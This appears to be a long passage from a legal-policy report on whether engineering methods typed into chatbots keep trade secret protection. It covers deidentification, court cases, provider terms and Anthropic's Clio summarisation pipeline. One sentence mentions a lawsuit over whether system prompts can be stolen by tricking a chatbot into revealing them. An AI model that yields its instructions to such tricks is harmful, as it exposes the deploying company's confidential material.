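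A research direction also reveals more when its source is known. If an unknown chemist writes that her team has given up on one compound to concentrate on another, readers see one opinion among thousands. If rivals know that she works for a leading drug company, they learn where a large budget is going and may conclude that the first compound failed.

The bearing rule is different because a competitor can test it on old maintenance records, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Knowing who wrote a rule could still help a competitor decide which to test first, and how much that saves depends on what each test costs. Suppose a competitor finds 50 bearing rules in a set of chats and only one works. If each test costs €500, knowing the right one in advance saves at most €24,500. If the 50 items were drug candidates that each needed a €5 million trial, knowing the right one could save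 up to €245 million.

| What the chat reveals | Can a stranger use it without a name? | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing rule | Yes, after testing it on old records | Which rule to test first |
| Trading strategy | Yes, after testing it on past prices | Which strategy to test first |
| Unpublished proof | Yes, after checking each step | Whom to credit |
| Research direction | Partly, as one idea among many | Who is paying for it, and how seriously to take it |
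| Trading position | Hardly | Whose trades to expect |

Deidentification protects some business secrets if it withstands the attacks described above. A fund worried about its positions should want its provider to use something like AURA, but the pump maker would gain almost nothing even from flawless deidentification.

Deidentification could even hurt the pump maker. If a rival began offering the same three-week warning, the company would want to show that the rule had come from its engineers' chats. That would be much harder to prove once the provider had cut the link between those chats and the engineers' accounts.

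## Whether a general way of solving problems can be a trade secret

Deidentification leaves the bearing rule intact, so if a rival learned it, the pump maker would have to rely on trade secret law. Information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A formula easily fits that definition, but much of what people explain to a chatbot is less specific, such as where to start, which version of a problem to try, and what not to bother with. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about whether an employer can own such knowledge.

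### The elements of a trade secret

In the United States, trade secret owners can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The applicable definition, in the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1839* (2021), covers all kinds of business, scientific and engineering information, including "methods, techniques, processes, procedures", whether or not anyone has written it down. So nothing in the statute excludes a way of solving problems.

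The international standard, Article 39 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS), sets the same three tests as American law in slightly different words. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats Article 39's wording almost exactly. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) describes the directive's definition as the first common to all member states.

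A method is secret if the people who normally deal with such things don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. The pump maker's rule can still be secret even if all 200 of its engineers know it and a second company has discovered it independently and is keeping it secret too. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret doesn't have to be new. But Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) explains that a rival may lawfully work it out by experiment or by taking the product apart. The law does not protect what anyone could easily learn that way.

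A trade secret's value has to come from its secrecy. Knowing that bearings need grease is worth a great deal to a pump maker, but it gives no advantage over other pump makers, who all know it too. American law accepts potential as well as actual value, so a method that nobody has used yet can qualify.

What counts as reasonable measures depends on the circumstances. In the Third Circuit's *SI Handling Systems, Inc. v. Michael E. Heisley* (1985), a leading American appeal case, a maker of factory transport systems had escorted its visitors, locked up sensitive files, stamped its drawings and required most employees to sign confidentiality agreements. The trial judge thought that was enough. (Whether an owner who types a method into a chatbot still meets this test, which was an issue in Trinidad v. OpenAI, is the subject of the next section.)

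A judge also needs to know exactly what the secret is, to separate it from common knowledge and tell the defendant what to stop doing. In SI Handling, the trial judge forbade three engineers from "concepting" any system of the kind their former employer made. The appeals court disliked the word and doubted that any court could enforce such an order.

### What workers may take with them

Trade secret law does not cover the general skill and knowledge that workers gain in a job and may take elsewhere. A court may have to make fine distinctions between such knowledge and trade secrets, as in SI Handling. The company sold Cartrac, a system in which a spinning tube between two rails drives cars around a factory. Several of its executives and engineers left and offered General Motors a similar system through a rival firm. The trial judge found 15 trade secrets and issued a preliminary order against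 using them. The appeals court, which only had to decide whether SI was likely to win at trial, kept eight and rejected seven.

Most of the eight were numbers or procedures. They included a test of the drive tubes, the tolerances of certain parts, the exact specifications of a bearing and a book of design formulas based partly on experiments. Another was a friction coefficient. SI's designers had built a safety margin into it, so nobody could discover it by measuring a finished system. The defendants argued that any competent engineer would have used the tube test, but the court questioned why SI's own competent engineers had taken years to start using it.

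The court rejected SI's claims to the names of cheaper suppliers and of the decision-makers at General Motors, because outsiders held that information and were free to share it. It also rejected a claim to "know-how" in systems engineering, which it took to mean the ability to solve new problems and enough experience to avoid repeating mistakes. The court accepted that this know-how was valuable and expensive to acquire, but held that employees keep it when they leave. In an earlier case, a company had won protection for charts and data sheets recording fifty years of experience. The Third Circuit read that ruling as covering the records, not the experience itself.

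English courts have sorted the same material into classes. Fowler, the sales manager of a company that sold fresh chicken, left to start a competing business and hired eight of his colleagues. The company objected to their use of customers' names and addresses, delivery routes and times, customers' requirements and prices, according to Quimbee's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd. v. Fowler*. In the first ruling on the dispute, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1984), the judge, Goulding, divided what employees know into three classes:

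1. trivial or public information, which they may use at any time;
2. confidential information that stays in their heads and becomes part of their skill, which they may use for themselves only after they leave;
3. specific trade secrets, which they may never use for anyone but the employer, even if they know them by heart.

The company lost both at trial and on appeal. Brightmine's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler and others* (1986) reports that the employees were free to use what they knew about customers and prices because they had signed no covenant restricting it. *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the appeal ruling, sets out several factors the judges listed to help identify a trade secret. One is whether an employee can easily isolate the information from other information she is free to use. This factor tends to count against a general method, because the method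 is mixed up with everything else its user knows about the subject.

In *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd* (1996), the English Court of Appeal said that the second and third classes are often very hard to tell apart, and held that the employer must show that the information is not part of the worker's own stock of knowledge. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint of Trade* (2007) describes a case in which the judge held that a worker's freedom to use acquired skill prevails when it conflicts with an employer's right to confidentiality. *Commercial Plastics Ltd v Vincent* (1964) put a company's "scheme of organisation and methods of business" in the same class as general technical knowledge.

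Article 1 of the EU directive also preserves employees' freedom to use "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of their work. The UK adopted the directive's definition of a trade secret before leaving the EU, which raised the question of whether Goulding's second class now counts as one. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Court of Appeal did not have to decide this in a 2021 dispute between two travel companies because the facts predated the directive.

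*The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy 2019) argues that American courts often fail to ask whether information is part of a worker's general skill. Courts in all fifty states accept that workers are free to use their general skill, but many ask only whether outsiders know the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. If the answer is no, they treat it as a secret. They therefore miss information that is secret but still belongs to the worker because she needs it to carry on in her profession, which is roughly Goulding's second class. The paradox is that the law encourages employers to share secrets with their staff, yet a secret loses protection if it becomes part of the staff's general skill.

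All these rules are meant to let people earn a living, a purpose that does not apply to an AI provider training on chats. The EU clause mentions only employees, so a provider might be unable to rely on it, even for a method that the pump maker's own engineers could take to a rival. A provider might have a better chance in the United States, where general skill does not count as a trade secret at all, and it could argue that this is true whoever the defendant is.

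### Combinations of known steps

Nearly every method consists of steps that somebody has already published. Engineers ordinarily record a pump's vibration, temperature and seal age, for example. But under TRIPS, information can be secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components" even when each component is public. This makes practical sense because a rival who learns the right combination can skip the work of finding it. If engineers routinely record 20 things about a pump, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and finding the three that predict a failure may take years.

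The argument succeeded in the Ninth Circuit's *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965). Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had spent four years developing a tape recorder that kept unusually accurate time. Earlier machines used a heavy flywheel to steady the tape, but the flywheel also made it harder for the motor to correct its speed quickly. Mincom removed the flywheel, lightened the other rotating parts and used a control system that could respond to a wider range of speed changes. Former employees then built a machine with the same accuracy in about 14 months.

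The court held that Mincom's general approach was not a secret, since an expert had testified that any technician in the field would arrive at it from well-known physics. The basic parts were not secret either, because a patent had disclosed them all. But the exact specifications of the parts, and the relationship between them, were a trade secret, because Mincom had arrived at them only after long trial and error. The court upheld a two-year ban on using them.

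Critics can answer that almost all competent work combines known steps. Someone who has mastered ten standard techniques can combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways, ignoring order, and most of those combinations have probably never appeared in print. If being unpublished made a combination secret, an employer could wait to see what a former engineer did next and then claim that combination. Graves (2025) argues that courts have neglected a good defence against secrets that owners assemble for a lawsuit, which is that the information was readily ascertainable. Courts tend to consider this defence for simple customer lists but overlook it in complex technology cases, where it may matter more.

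The judges in the Mincom case also recognised that restricting what former employees may use weakens their bargaining power and makes it harder for them to start businesses. The burden is greatest for the most specialised people. But without any protection, employers would have to limit what their staff tell one another.

The objection is strong against a loose list of techniques, but much weaker against a combination with fixed settings. Mincom's former engineers remained free to build another light, quick-correcting recorder, provided they did not use the same specifications or close equivalents. A company that claims more broadly may get no protection. In OpenJurist's *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc*, a ski maker wanted the court to treat its entire ski as a trade secret, but that claim failed at trial and on appeal. However, a rival can get around a narrow claim more easily.

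### Five methods, from vague to exact

The table evaluates five examples on the three questions that matter most for a general method, assuming the owner of each example has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

| Method | Generally known? | Valuable because secret? | Precise enough for a court? | Can the law protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Split the problem into parts" | Yes | No | No | No |
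| "Attack the version of the equation with an external force" | Yes, as an option | Perhaps, as a hint | Barely | Probably not |
| An underwriter's prompt library | The questions, mostly; the collection, no | Yes, if it is hard to recreate | Yes | Often |
| The pump maker's rule with its thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A record of approaches that failed | No | Yes, if failures were costly | Yes, if written down | The record, yes; the remembered lessons, often not |

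Schoolchildren are taught to split a problem into parts. An engineer who explained which parts to split a bearing failure into, and in what order to examine them, would be disclosing something much more specific, and a court would have to decide separately whether that was a trade secret.

As a second example, suppose a mathematician wants to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, and tells a chatbot to work on the version with an outside force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of its million-dollar prize problem allows for that version, so the option is public. But a rival who read the log would learn that an expert considers it the promising one.

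That judgement may be secret and could save a rival months, but it is very close to the problem-solving ability that SI could not claim. A court would also struggle to decide what to forbid, since it could hardly stop people from working on a published problem. Value is probably less of an obstacle, because although mathematicians mostly compete for credit, the prize gives a correct hint some potential economic value. If she had also typed the particular force she had in mind and the estimates that made it work, she would have disclosed something much closer to a formula.

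An underwriter, who decides whom an insurer should cover and at what price, might write 60 chatbot prompts, each listing what to ask about one type of building and how to weigh the answers. Any insurer knows to ask what the roof is made of, but the tested collection may still be secret, and the American definition of a trade secret expressly includes compilations. Ropes & Gray consider a structured library a stronger candidate than isolated prompts because it records what an organisation has learned and gives consistent results. But if a competent underwriter could write an equally good set in two weeks, its secrecy would be worth only about two weeks' work, and a court might well find it readily ascertainable.

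Some of the knowledge in the library may also belong to employees rather than the company. The Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets* describes a Massachusetts case in which the court held that a system for managing data on weapons projects was part of a former employee's general skill, partly because he had known much of it before he took the job. An underwriter who had brought half of her prompts from a previous employer could make the same argument. Courts have not settled how to treat prompts. In one recent lawsuit, the parties dispute whether system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its own chatbot, are trade secrets that a competitor can steal by tricking the chatbot into revealing them.

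The pump maker has the best case of the five. Its thresholds, such as the 200-day seal age, resemble SI's friction coefficient and book of formulas. The Third Circuit placed such formulas "at the very core" of what trade secret law protects.

Even so, the rule could lose its protection if the company sells alarms to its customers. A customer could estimate the age threshold by recording the seal's age each time an alarm went off. No alarm would come before day 200, and if 50 alarms were spread evenly between day 200 and day 1,000, the earliest would come at about day 216 on average. A customer with the sensor readings could narrow down the other thresholds in a similar way, and all of this would be lawful reverse engineering. Under the Pennsylvania law that applied in SI Handling, a product that people can reverse engineer gets no protection, even if the defendant remembered how it worked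 instead of reverse engineering it. A provider or a rival accused of taking the rule from chats could try the same defence.

The thresholds are also easier to protect than the idea of looking at the seal. If ordinary engineering knowledge would lead a bearing specialist to consider the seal's age, the idea is no more a trade secret than Mincom's general approach was. If specialists don't know to consider it, the idea might qualify by itself, since Mincom's approach failed because it was known, not because it was general. Protecting the idea matters because a rival that knows the seal's age is important may be able to work out its own thresholds from its own maintenance records.

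### Approaches that failed

Lawyers use the term "negative trade secret" for secret knowledge of what does not work. Suppose the pump maker tested 12 other combinations of measurements, at €20,000 each, before it found the rule. A rival that would otherwise have tried all 12 could save €240,000 by reading the results. Giri, Pastor and Freed write in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* that anyone who knows where the dead ends are can avoid spending money on them. Users' corrections to a chatbot often contain this kind of knowledge.

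Judges used to be wary of treating a general way of solving problems as a trade secret. The Third Circuit doubted that Pennsylvania law let an employer claim what its staff had learned from past mistakes. In the Mincom case, the trial judge had forbidden the former employees from using their "knowledge of what not to do", but the Ninth Circuit struck out that prohibition. People cannot keep such knowledge out of their work, so the only practical way to enforce the ban would have been to stop them from working on that type of machine at all.

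Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) describes how attitudes have since moved "from exclusion to recognition". Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* considers negative trade secrets generally protectable in California, though hard to distinguish from an employee's skill. A written record makes that distinction easier. The pump maker could show a court its 12 test reports, and any copies a rival had made would also be evidence. If an engineer only remembered that humidity readings had been useless, the company would find it much harder to separate that lesson from her experience.

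However, Steptoe's *Total Recall* points out that a person can misappropriate a trade secret by remembering it, without taking any documents. Proving it is the harder problem. A rival that uses the pump maker's thresholds may leave traces in its software, but one that avoids a dead end only skips a test, and there may be many innocent reasons to skip it.

Pedraza-Fariña argues in *Spill Your Trade Secrets* that courts should exclude technical knowledge of failures from trade secret protection where progress is fast, knowledge is spread across many firms, and the local community has a habit of sharing, because weak protection is then more likely to lead to open exchange than to extra secrecy. These conditions may fit a university town full of software companies better than the pump industry.

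### What the law leaves out

Trade secret law can protect a method if its owner can write it down exactly and competent people in the field do not know it and could not easily work it out. It can cover fairly general ideas. But the more general an idea is, the harder it is to show that nobody else had it and that it is more than one person's good judgement.

Methods that fail this test may still be worth a lot of money. In its licensing agreements, SI promised to make its employees' know-how available to licensees, so other companies were bargaining for what the court later refused to protect. AI providers have a similar reason to want such know-how. An expert who tells a chatbot which approach to try first, and why the obvious one will fail, gives it guidance that could help with many problems besides her own, though she may have no trade secret in any of it.

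## Whether typing a method into a chatbot gives up the secret

The pump maker's rule, thresholds included, would probably count as a trade secret as long as only its own engineers knew it. Once one of them types it into her personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI has a copy too, and some American lawyers think this ends the protection. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* concludes that giving confidential information to a public chatbot without safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". The argument has three premises:

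1. The law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it.
2. A consumer chatbot's terms allow the provider to read chats and train on them, and do not oblige it to keep them confidential.
3. An owner who tells a secret to someone with no duty of confidence has not taken reasonable measures.

If all three are true, the company loses its secret when the engineer sends the message, even if nobody at OpenAI reads it and no rival ever learns the rule.

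### Measures that fail once

Measures to protect a secret can be reasonable even if they fail. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case in which the Fourth Circuit, a US appeals court, let a software company's claim proceed because the company had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. The defendants argued that agreements alone were not enough, but the judges said that what is reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. The court ruled on the complaint, before any evidence was considered, but the pump maker could describe similar agreements and probably more.

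It also matters who typed in the rule. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must take the measures to keep it secret, and the owner is the company. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone who uses the service for an organisation to have authority to accept the terms for it. Users also promise that they have all the rights needed to provide their input. An engineer who disobeys instructions by pasting in the rule has no such authority, so the company does not appear to have consented to anything.

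Employers have started to treat such cases as employee wrongdoing. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, two companies sued a former employee who they say used the AI service Otter to transcribe confidential meetings and kept access after losing his job, according to Reinhart's *Trade Secrets and Generative AI*. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* reports a similar complaint in Colorado over an unapproved note-taking app.

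The excuse works less well for a company that knew what its employees were typing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned ChatGPT after its engineers put source code into it in 2023. If the pump maker never told its engineers what they could type, or noticed what they were typing and did nothing, a judge is unlikely to call their 6,000 stored chats a slip. The standard may also be rising. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, the trade secrets attorney James Pooley expects that owners will have to do more to show they took reasonable measures, and compares the change to the effect hacking had on the same test.

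### A provider is not the public

OpenAI's consumer terms let users keep ownership of their input but contain no promise to keep it confidential. Under OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, outside contractors who read the engineer's chat must keep it confidential, but they owe that duty to OpenAI, not to the pump maker.

A rule typed into a chatbot is still not generally known, because it has been disclosed to only one company. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, cites a California appeals court that thought even a secret posted on the internet might survive if the posting was obscure or short-lived enough, and a message in a provider's log is more obscure than that. But the owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the rule secret. A company that left its only copy on a train would not have been careful, even if it got the copy back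 unread.

A better objection is that the provider may have some duty to the engineer. Under American law, using a secret is misappropriation if it was acquired in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret "or limit the use" of it. If the engineer has opted out of training, OpenAI has promised not to train on her new chats, which looks like a duty to limit the use. No court appears to have tested this argument, and it would not help a user who left training on, which is the default.

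### Trinidad v. OpenAI

The main ruling on the question is the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, which Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 5 January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, said she had used ChatGPT to develop several "protocols and frameworks" for giving AI systems a lasting identity and letting them work together. She accused OpenAI of turning these into products, including ChatGPT Agent, and, after she sent the company a notice of ownership, of disabling the persona she had built.

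Tigar dismissed the trade secret claim because Trinidad had not alleged any measure to keep her frameworks secret. She said she had developed them in ChatGPT, so she must have shared them with OpenAI. He quoted a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, under which an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right.

Trinidad responded that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of what ChatGPT produced for her, and that the terms were a coercive contract she had no chance to negotiate. Tigar held that owning an idea does not make it secret. He also held that by accepting the terms she had consented to disclosing the frameworks, whether or not that consent was enforceable as a contract.

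The pump maker could distinguish its case on several grounds. Trinidad was both the owner and the typist, so nobody had disobeyed her. She had no confidentiality agreements to point to, and the pump maker presumably has 200. Her frameworks also took shape inside the chats, whereas the bearing rule existed, and the company guarded it, before any engineer opened ChatGPT. (Trinidad even relied on her own online publications of the work, which would have been awkward for a claim of secrecy on any theory.)

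The judge found her whole account "highly improbable", and other courts had dismissed her similar suits against AI companies as frivolous. A weak case argued without a lawyer is a poor test of a legal question, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other judges. But the principle from *Monsanto* doesn't depend on these weaknesses, and a company whose own managers put the rule into a consumer account would have difficulty avoiding it.

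The ruling fits a lone researcher much better than it fits the pump maker. A mathematician who works out half a proof with ChatGPT, on a personal account with the default settings, discloses the method as she develops it to a company that has no duty to keep it confidential, so she is never the only one who knows it. Unless she took some precaution, such as using an account under different terms, her position is close to Trinidad's.

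No later ruling on a trade secret typed into a chatbot seems to have displaced *Trinidad*. In *員工擅自將營業秘密輸入 ChatGPT 法院判恐失保密保護*, a Taiwanese news report of 19 November, 葉 (2026) still treats it as the leading case.

### United States v. Heppner

Lawyers often cite *Trinidad* alongside a second decision that does not involve trade secrets. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents found about 31 of these reports when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients and lawyers out of evidence, and work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

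In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The judge also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

That last finding is the one that bears on trade secrets. A judge who thinks the provider's policy rules out any reasonable expectation of confidentiality probably won't read a duty of confidence into it when a pump maker sues. But the policy Rakoff cited dates from February 2025, and Claude's consumer users can now refuse to have their chats used for training. Refusing removes one of the facts he relied on, though it doesn't create a duty of confidence.

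The rest of the reasoning applies poorly to trade secrets. Courts interpret privilege narrowly because it withholds evidence from them. That concern doesn't justify reading trade secret law narrowly, because judges can examine secrets under protective orders. The rules on sharing also differ. A client who shows a lawyer's advice to an outside business partner will usually lose the privilege even if the partner promises to keep it confidential, but a pump maker that shows its rule to a supplier under the same promise keeps its secret.

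*Heppner* is contested even as a ruling on privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says commentators overstate the ruling when they claim that any use of AI waives privilege. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the decision flawed and a threat to people who use AI to get legal help. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, another court reached the opposite conclusion about AI materials at about the same time, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

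### Whether deidentification is a reasonable measure

Removing users' names before anyone reads or trains on their chats probably doesn't help the owner of a secret, though a provider could argue that it gives users some protection. No court appears to have decided the question.

Relying on the provider to deidentify the logs does not by itself defeat an owner's claim to have protected the secret. A company that keeps its drawings in a bank vault relies on the bank's guards, and choosing the vault counts as a protective measure. But the measures must keep the information itself secret, and deidentification leaves the bearing rule intact. Cutting the title block off a drawing before handing it to strangers likewise does not keep the design secret. The investment fund with copper to sell would have a better argument, because its secret is worth little without the fund's name.

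A contract can supply what Tigar found missing. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement bans training without consent and also requires each side to protect the other's confidential information, use it only for the purposes of the agreement, and pass it only to people with equally strict obligations. IPWatchdog compares such terms to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect a secret. Ropes & Gray similarly interprets the early rulings as depending on what the provider was allowed to do with the information.

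| Arrangement | Who takes the measure? | Does the provider owe the company confidence? | Would it count as reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider deidentifies the chat | The provider | No | Probably not |
| The engineer opts out of training | The engineer | No, though it has promised not to train | Doubtful alone |
| The company buys accounts under a confidentiality agreement | The company | Yes | Probably, along with internal rules |
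| The company runs a model on its own systems | The company | No provider receives the chat | Very likely, if access is limited |

Even the business agreement may not be enough by itself to protect a secret. IPWatchdog considers the question open and expects judges to ask which employees had access, what the company's policy allowed them to enter and whether it trained them. The agreement also omits the confidentiality clause from its list of clauses that survive termination, although OpenAI must normally delete the customer's content within 30 days. An owner who wants a secret to last for decades would want to negotiate for that clause to survive.

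### What the owner could sue for

Even if a judge accepts that the rule is still a trade secret, the pump maker has to show that somebody misappropriated it. It can show that the defendant acquired the rule knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through "improper means". The United States Code defines these to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Or it can show that the defendant disclosed or used the rule without consent, and knew or had reason to know that it came through improper means or from someone with a duty to protect it.

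OpenAI did none of the things on the list of improper means. The engineer typed the rule voluntarily, after promising that she had the right to, and accepted terms that allow training. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) argues that a provider could not become the rightful owner of a secret it picked up this way, but that a consumer user would find it very hard to enforce rights in the secret without a promise of confidentiality.

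The pump maker might do better with a less familiar clause, under which a person who learns a secret by accident or mistake can be liable for using it after finding out that it is a secret, unless that person has already materially changed position. The company could therefore notify OpenAI as soon as it discovered the engineer's message. OpenAI might reply that she had typed it on purpose, or that it had already trained a model on the text. If OpenAI had unlinked the chat from her account, it might be able to find the message only by searching for the rule, which the pump maker would have to send again.

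The pump maker would have a harder case against a rival that gets the rule by asking a chatbot an ordinary question about bearings. The rival has no reason to suspect that the answer came from another company's engineer, and OpenAI's terms warn only that users may receive similar output. The case would be stronger if the rival had set out to extract the secret. Hrdy (2025), in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, notes that courts have treated data scraping as improper means, especially where the terms of use forbid it. Written Description also cites an empirical study suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI, which might help the pump maker a little.

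### Why others may find the same rule

A rival may also lawfully discover the rule independently or work it out from the pump maker's alarms. Sprankling explains that the law protects trade secrets less strongly than patents because they are easier to get and can last indefinitely, while a patent gives its holder a monopoly for only 20 years. If a secret's holder could stop independent discoverers, it would have a permanent monopoly on something it had never told the public, and its competitors could not know what they had to avoid discovering.

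This freedom matters more now that AI can do much of the discovering. A rival could have a model test every combination of three out of 20 measurements in its own maintenance records, 1,140 in all, and learn that vibration, temperature and seal age predict failures best. Sprankling expects that courts will eventually judge whether information is "readily ascertainable" by what AI can find rather than what people can. Under that standard, the pump maker could lose its protection without any leak. It could best argue that a model needs years of failure records to find the rule, and that outsiders don't have them.

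### Proving use without a name

Suppose a rival does start offering a three-week warning. To trace it back to the chats, the pump maker would have to show that:

- its engineers' chats containing the rule were in the provider's training data;
- the model learned the rule from those chats, and not from another source;
- the rival got the rule from the model, and not from its own records, a customer or a former employee.

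Trade secret owners rarely have direct evidence that someone used their secret, so they rely on coincidences that are hard to explain innocently. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* collects examples. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a rival showed advanced self-driving features ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the complaint described two products with identical bugs.

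The bearing rule offers some evidence of the same kind. If a designer might plausibly choose any of 21 seal ages, nine vibration limits and ten temperature limits, there are 1,890 possible combinations, so a rival would be unlikely to choose the same three settings independently. The chance is higher than 1 in 1,890, though, because bearings fail for the same physical reasons everywhere and engineers like round numbers. A shared seal age of 197 days would therefore be much better evidence than one of 200. A match would show at most that the rule came from the pump maker, not that it came through a chatbot.

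The timing argument from *WeRide* is weak here because there is no last day at work to count from. A model might learn the rule in one year and output it to the rival in another. Beck Reed Riden adds that leaders of AI companies admit they cannot fully explain how their models produce an output.

Deidentification makes it harder to prove who typed the method into the chatbot. A search of the provider's training data for the three thresholds might turn up the engineer's message, but without her name and account, the company would need its own copy to show that she wrote it. That copy could be lost if the engineer deletes her chat in alarm. She cannot restore a deleted chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, though a deidentified copy may remain.

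Logs that identify the user are much more useful in court. In November 2026 the hospitality company Dorsia sued over a former engineer's move to a rival, and its complaint drew on his conversations with Claude in an account the company paid for. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, the complaint alleges that Claude's responses included a warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him.

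A company can lose a trade secret suit even when it can name the people it believes took the secret. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI and named former employees who it said had taken its source code there, one of them by uploading all of it to a personal cloud account. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. She dismissed it again in June without permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The pump maker would have neither a named employee nor a record of a transfer to connect a rival to the rule.

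The pump maker might recover little money even if it sued the provider and won. OpenAI's consumer terms exclude lost profits and cap its total liability at $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. For an engineer paying $20 a month, the cap is $240. The pump maker could argue that it never agreed to the terms because its engineer had no authority to accept them, but then it would have no contract to rely on either. OpenAI's business agreement allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but it generally caps the total at a year's fees unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Consumer users can go to court, instead of arbitration, for an order to stop misappropriation. Such an order would help the pump maker more than damages would, provided the court issued it before a rival learned the rule.

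## How a method can be learned from records that name nobody

A court order can protect the pump maker's rule only until a rival learns it. The rule could get from the provider's logs to a rival through a person who reads it in a chat, a program that includes it in a summary of many chats, or a model that learns it in training.

Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, a post on the technology law site internetcases, concludes that anonymisation "can eliminate identity without eliminating competitive value". Brown imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The vendor first removes the names, customer details and serial numbers. A competitor would gain little from learning when one machine failed, but could gain a great deal from learning that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance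 history predicts a failure three weeks ahead. That knowledge lies in the relationship among many records, and removing names leaves the relationship intact.

Brown extends the argument to the categories a company uses. If a manufacturer has learned to sort its bearing failures into 40 types, the list of types shows which differences it found worth tracking, even if every record is deleted.

There is some market evidence that deidentified business records keep their value. Brown points to Google's proposed $10 million purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data, which Google said could be useful for developing products and training AI models. It is unclear from the price how much of the value comes from the airline's methods, since years of ordinary office emails are also useful for training.

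### Reading the log

A reader can learn the bearing rule from one chat, because the engineer states all of it in one message. It is unclear whether anyone who could use the rule will ever see that message.

People at the providers read chats. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily rate whole conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers at Anthropic read 200 conversations to check a program's summaries. Half were random chats from consumer accounts, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half. A small number of employees can also open individual chats, for example to enforce the usage policy.

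Suppose 500 reviewers each read 50 chats a day for 250 working days, or 6.25 million chats in a year. If the provider picked those chats at random from 10 billion, about four would come from the pump maker's 6,000. Most reviewers would probably see nothing remarkable in those four. The risk would be higher if the provider picked out difficult technical chats and hired engineers to judge the replies, a sensible way to improve a model's engineering skills.

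### How Clio summarises chats

No team could read enough chats to find out what millions of people use a chatbot for, so Anthropic built Clio, a tool that has language models do the reading. A normal run works like this:

1. A small model summarises each chat in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns.
2. A program converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into groups with similar meanings.
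3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3.

Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff, so Clio is meant to protect companies' names as well as people's. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw chats contained private information by this definition, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries. No group description scored below 4 for privacy.

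The grades measure how much a text narrows down who it is about. In the examples for the grading model, a request for a jingle that names a start-up scores 2, and a programming question about Python lists and sets scores 5. The bearing rule with no names would probably also score 5, so its score would not lead Clio to remove it.

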